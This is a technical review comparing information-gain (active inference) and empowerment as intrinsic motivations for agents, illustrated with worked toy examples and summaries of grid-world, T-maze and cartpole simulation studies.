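Hafner, Ortega, Friston and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, treat information gain and empowerment as members of one family. Their agent minimises the KL divergence between the actual and target joint distributions of its observations, O, and some other variable, Z. This objective rewards the agent for making its observations match the target and for making O and Z informative about each other.

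The agent's motivation depends on the choice of Z. If Z is the hidden state or the model's parameters, the agent seeks information gain. If Z is the agent's actions, it seeks a generalised empowerment, measured over all future observations instead of only the last one. Because this quantity depends on the actions the agent really takes, it is again actual empowerment, which Hafner and colleagues call "realized".

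The target must allow observations to depend on actions. If it treats the two as independent, the information term disappears and the agent maximises only action entropy, which is 2 bits for the dead buttons. Hafner and colleagues list maximising action entropy as a separate objective, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, so their scheme separates the two quantities that are conflated in the earlier arguments.

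Their family is very broad. They point out that the divergence can describe any system that has settled into a pattern, by using that pattern as the target. Even expected free energy fits only with a target that includes the entropy of the agent's actual observations. So although both motivations belong to this family, that doesn't make either a special case of the other.

Another attempt to connect empowerment and active inference, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), derives a form of empowerment by reversing the sign of a regularisation term in the free energy. The two objectives then share that term, but one agent maximises it and the other minimises it.

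Wilson and colleagues propose a weaker connection that is easier to defend. They treat empowerment as a measure of how much control an agent has, and hypothesise that exploring increases it. An agent that minimises free energy would then gain control without having empowerment as a goal. The unknown light switch fits this hypothesis, because learning the wiring gives the agent control over the lamp. But seeking information can also reduce empowerment, as when someone steps into a vault to look inside and the door locks behind them.

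## When do seeking information and seeking control lead to different actions?

Seeking information and seeking control lead to different actions when an agent can learn about something it cannot influence, or can influence something it already understands. The three small cases below are hypothetical.

### A coin, a grid and two levers

In the first case, a machine flips a fair coin every minute in full view of the agent. Seeing each result gives the agent 1 bit of state information gain, but its empowerment is zero because nothing it does affects the result. If the agent prefers all observations equally, minimising expected free energy, G, keeps it watching for as long as the machine runs. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after the example of a curious agent that gets stuck watching television static. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain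 and Causal Model Construction*, cite the problem when they propose empowerment as a better motivation for learning about causes.

The flickering screen in the previous section was as random as the coin but gave no information gain, because its state stayed the same while the observation varied. Its randomness therefore counted as ambiguity. The coin's state does vary, and the observation shows it exactly. A designer could model the same television either way, and that choice would determine whether the agent watches it.

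In the second case, the agent is on a 5 × 5 grid, sees its own position and knows where every move leads. It can learn nothing new from any observation, so information gain is zero in every cell. As on the grid in the first section, one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits in a corner and 2.32 bits at the centre. It is also 2.32 bits in the other eight interior cells, but two-step empowerment is highest at the centre, because the agent can reach 13 cells from there and at most 12 from anywhere else. An agent that seeks control two steps ahead therefore goes to the centre, while one that seeks only information has no reason to move.

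In the third case, one lever lights a red lamp and another lights a green lamp, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Until the agent tries one, the levers offer 1 bit of parameter information gain and no empowerment, like the unknown light switch. After that, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment and nothing left to learn about the levers. If the coin machine is in the same room, an agent that seeks state information will then watch the coin, while one that seeks control will stay with the levers.

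At first, the coin and the levers offer the same amount of information, but only the levers offer any control. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) makes the general point that two tests can have equal information gain even when only one affects which goals the agent can achieve.

Yiu and colleagues argue that an agent that learns an accurate causal model will "necessarily increase" its empowerment. This is true of the levers, but not in every case. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a light switch works and thinks that otherwise the lamp will stay dark. Its empowerment, calculated from those beliefs, is 0.76 bits. If the agent tries the switch and it doesn't work, its empowerment falls to zero. If the switch works, its empowerment rises to 1 bit. The average after the test is 0.9 bits, which is still higher than before.

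Furutanpey and Dustdar designed their agent, PRIME, to avoid the coin. They point out that seeing the state directly doesn't make state information gain zero, but leaves it equal to the entropy of the predicted state. PRIME therefore ignores this term. It values parameter information gain and subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, for transitions that would remain random even if the agent knew how the world worked:

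value = I(Θ;S′) − λ × H(S′|Θ)

Here S′ is the next state. If λ is 0.5, the levers are worth 1 bit before the first pull, a coin known to be fair is worth −0.5 bits, and every cell of the known grid is worth zero. The penalty keeps the agent away from noise but gives it no reason to seek control, so the agent values a working switch no more than a blank wall.

PRIME's motivation also weakens over training. In a 10 × 10 maze, the agent reached the exit in 79% of episodes at its peak, but in only 4% by the end of training. This fits the theory, because a fully learned maze offers no more parameter information. Empowerment doesn't decline in this way, because repeated visits to a junction don't change how many exits it has.

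### A maze with a cue and two traps

Wilson and colleagues use a simplified T-maze to argue that seeking information also increases control. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and both arrangements are equally likely. The agent acts twice and can go left, right or to a cue, where a sign shows which arm has the cheese. An agent that enters an arm is trapped there, so it makes the same observation again whatever it does next. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't work out that the sign will be useful later.

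| Situation | What the next action can lead to | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Either arm: cheese or shock, equally likely. Cue: one of two signs, equally likely | 1 bit |
| In an arm | The same observation, whatever the agent does | 0 bits |
| After reading the sign | Cheese, shock or the sign again, as the agent chooses | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |

The chain rule from the previous section confirms the value at the start. Suppose the agent goes to the cue half the time. Wilson and colleagues' model has one hidden state covering both arms and one for each sign, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each observation identifies the state, so I(S;O) is 1.5 bits. The cue gives 1 bit of state information gain and the arms give none, so the average is 0.5 bits. Subtracting this from 1.5 bits leaves 1 bit of control.

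The arms give no information gain only because the model treats them as a single state that produces cheese or shock at random. If being with the cheese and being with the shock were separate states, entering an arm would also give 1 bit, because it reveals where the cheese was. The cue would then be no more informative than an arm, and the agent's preferences would determine its choice. Empowerment would still be 1 bit, now calculated as 2 − 1, because it depends only on actions and observations, not on how a designer defines the hidden states.

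In the original model, both motivations lead the agent to the cue. An agent that minimises G goes there for the information, and one that maximises empowerment goes there because the alternative would trap it. Biehl and colleagues' formula, which leaves out what the agent will learn on the way, also gives the cue a higher value than the alternative, 1 bit compared with zero.

The two motivations lead to different actions at the second step. An agent that prefers cheese enters the arm that has it, and its empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to zero. If the task lasted longer, an agent that maximised empowerment would stay at the cue and never get the cheese.

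Wilson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that empowerment "need not be added as an explicit objective". They argue that minimising free energy already leads to accurate beliefs and to actions that preserve the ability to form them. The first step of the maze fits this conclusion, but the second doesn't. They acknowledge that the result depends on preferences, and that an agent that likes repeated observations or makes inference errors would go straight into an arm.

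The result also depends on what counts as an observation. The standard software version of the T-maze has 24 possible observations, which are combinations of the agent's position, the reward and the sign. Each action leads to a different position, so the observations already reveal which action the agent took. Empowerment is therefore at its maximum before the agent reads the sign, and reading it can't increase empowerment further. Wilson and colleagues built a smaller maze for this reason. They suggest calculating empowerment only from the types of observation that the agent has preferences about. If it is calculated from the reward alone, reading the sign again raises empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58, but the calculation then depends on preferences, which the original definition of empowerment leaves out.

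They also distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. Wilson and colleagues say that the two are the same in their maze because they gave the agent the true probabilities. That holds if one averages over both arrangements of the cheese and shock. But once the cheese is on the left, going left is certain to lead to it, and objective empowerment is 1.58 bits from the start. The sign then increases only subjective empowerment, because the agent could already reach the cheese but didn't know how.

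*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the earlier distinction between potential and actual empowerment as a bound. Actual empowerment, the mutual information under an agent's own policy, can't exceed potential empowerment, which is the empowerment of the agent's state. The cheese-loving agent always goes to the cue and then to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout. Wilson and colleagues report subjective potential empowerment, the only one of these measures that rises when the agent reads the cue.

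They infer that people will have to govern AI systems differently as the systems' empowerment grows, moving from physical constraints to shaping preferences and then to social and normative influence. They base this on a simulation of one agent whose empowerment was 0, 1 or 1.58 bits at different points in a maze, and they did not test any method of governance.

### Comparisons in fully visible worlds

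In the T-maze, the agent's preference for cheese separates the two motivations. Simulations by Rubén Moreno-Bote's group in Barcelona compare whole patterns of behaviour, with the maximum occupancy principle as a third option. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as the expected sum, over all future steps, of

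γᵗ × [α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s,a)]

The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. The first entropy is high when the agent varies its actions, and the second is high when the world responds unpredictably. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. If β is positive, the agent can have the coin problem. When the researchers made one of four rooms move the agent about at random, larger values of β drew it to that room. Agents that looked further ahead spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food in it.

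*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) tested the three principles in a grid world and on a cartpole, a cart that moves from side to side with a pole hinged on top. The agents could see the full state of both. The empowerment agent favoured unstable balance points, such as the upright pole, where small pushes lead to very different results. The active inference agent settled into a small set of actions. Only the maximum occupancy agent kept varying its behaviour, and on the cartpole it swung the pole from side to side.

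Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe similar tests in more detail. Their empowerment agent looked five steps ahead in the grid and three on the cartpole, while the active inference agent looked 200 steps ahead. In the grid, the empowerment agent moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also proved that the active inference agent's best policy is deterministic unless options tie. In a deterministic world with discounting, that agent acts exactly like one that gets one point for every step it stays alive.

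In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer objects that the ambiguity term has no effect when the agent sees the full state, because ambiguity is then zero. If the world is also deterministic and familiar, as in the 5 × 5 grid, there is no information to gain, so the active inference agent was acting on its preferences alone. This is a serious problem for using these results to compare information with control. Kiefer also disputes the conclusion that active inference reduces behaviour to a single policy, because the generalised free energy rewards an agent for spreading its choices.

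### Two food sources

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote repeated the comparison with hidden states. Their 5 × 5 grid has food sites in two opposite corners. The agent starts with limited energy and can store up to 30 units. Each step uses one unit, and finding food adds 15. At each step, a full site has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a site has food only by standing on it. Anywhere else, it is equally likely to observe the site as full or empty, whatever the site's true state.

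The active inference agent minimises risk plus ambiguity, and its only preference is to avoid running out of energy. The maximum occupancy agent has β set to zero, so it values only variety in its own actions. It has the same five actions everywhere until it runs out of energy, so it favours one action over another only to survive. Both agents have a discount factor of 0.99, so they plan roughly 100 steps ahead. The third agent maximises five-step empowerment over its position, its energy and what it observes about the food.

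The active inference agent's behaviour depended on how strictly it followed its scores. At the loosest setting, it visited most of the grid and survived for 539 steps on average. At the strictest, it survived for 4,883 steps and spent 99.8% of its time on one food site. At the setting where its lifespan was closest to the maximum occupancy agent's, it travelled between the food sites 3.8 times per 1,000 steps, compared with the other agent's 13.3.

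These figures also depend on the penalty for running out of energy. A penalty of about 1,382 was consistent with the agent's stated preferences, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100 because the higher value made the agent too cautious to explore much. With no penalty, loosely controlled agents preferred to run out of energy. The strictest agents behaved almost identically at all three penalties.

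The empowerment agent also went to a food site and stayed nearby, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that empowerment and active inference lead to similar behaviour. But their grid can't separate the two motivations, because standing on a food site both protects the agent from starvation and removes 1 bit of ambiguity. The active inference agent could be staying there for either reason.

The empowerment agent may be staying for a third reason. It looks only five steps ahead, and the other site is eight steps away, so it can't consider one site while at the other. The researchers limited the horizon because a longer one would have taken too much computation. An agent that could see both sites might or might not travel between them, and testing this would require a longer horizon. Separating energy from information would require a lookout point away from the food.

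### Ice and lava

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) separate seeking information from seeking control in an experiment in *From Curiosity to Competence*. The agent starts in the corner of a grid with walls, lava that kills it and ice that makes it slip in random directions. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. To reach the larger part of the grid, it has to pass through a gap between walls and lava, then either cross the ice or take a longer, more reliable route.

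Over 10,000 steps, an agent that maximised information gain about the effects of its actions explored the most, but often died by slipping from the ice into the lava. In theory, the agent should gain little information from the ice once it has learned the odds of slipping, but learning them takes many slips. An agent that maximised one-step empowerment stayed where it started and never died.

The empowerment agent had the same problem as an agent with two untried levers. Its model initially treated every next state as equally likely, whatever the agent did, so places it had never visited appeared to offer no control. In familiar places away from the hazards, its three actions led to three different positions or directions. This gave it log₂ 3 bits of empowerment even when it faced a wall, so nowhere else looked better than the start.

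Mantiuk and colleagues also added the two motivations together. The combined agent explored most of the grid and kept away from the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there. It discovered more new states per death than agents with only one of the motivations. Adding the motivations would have made no difference if both had ranked the agent's actions in the same order.

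The information-seeking agent had no preferences and could see its own position, so this experiment tests parameter information gain, not all of G. In a second version, the agents had to learn their own description of the grid from images. The empowerment agent then explored all of its starting room but still didn't get through the gap.
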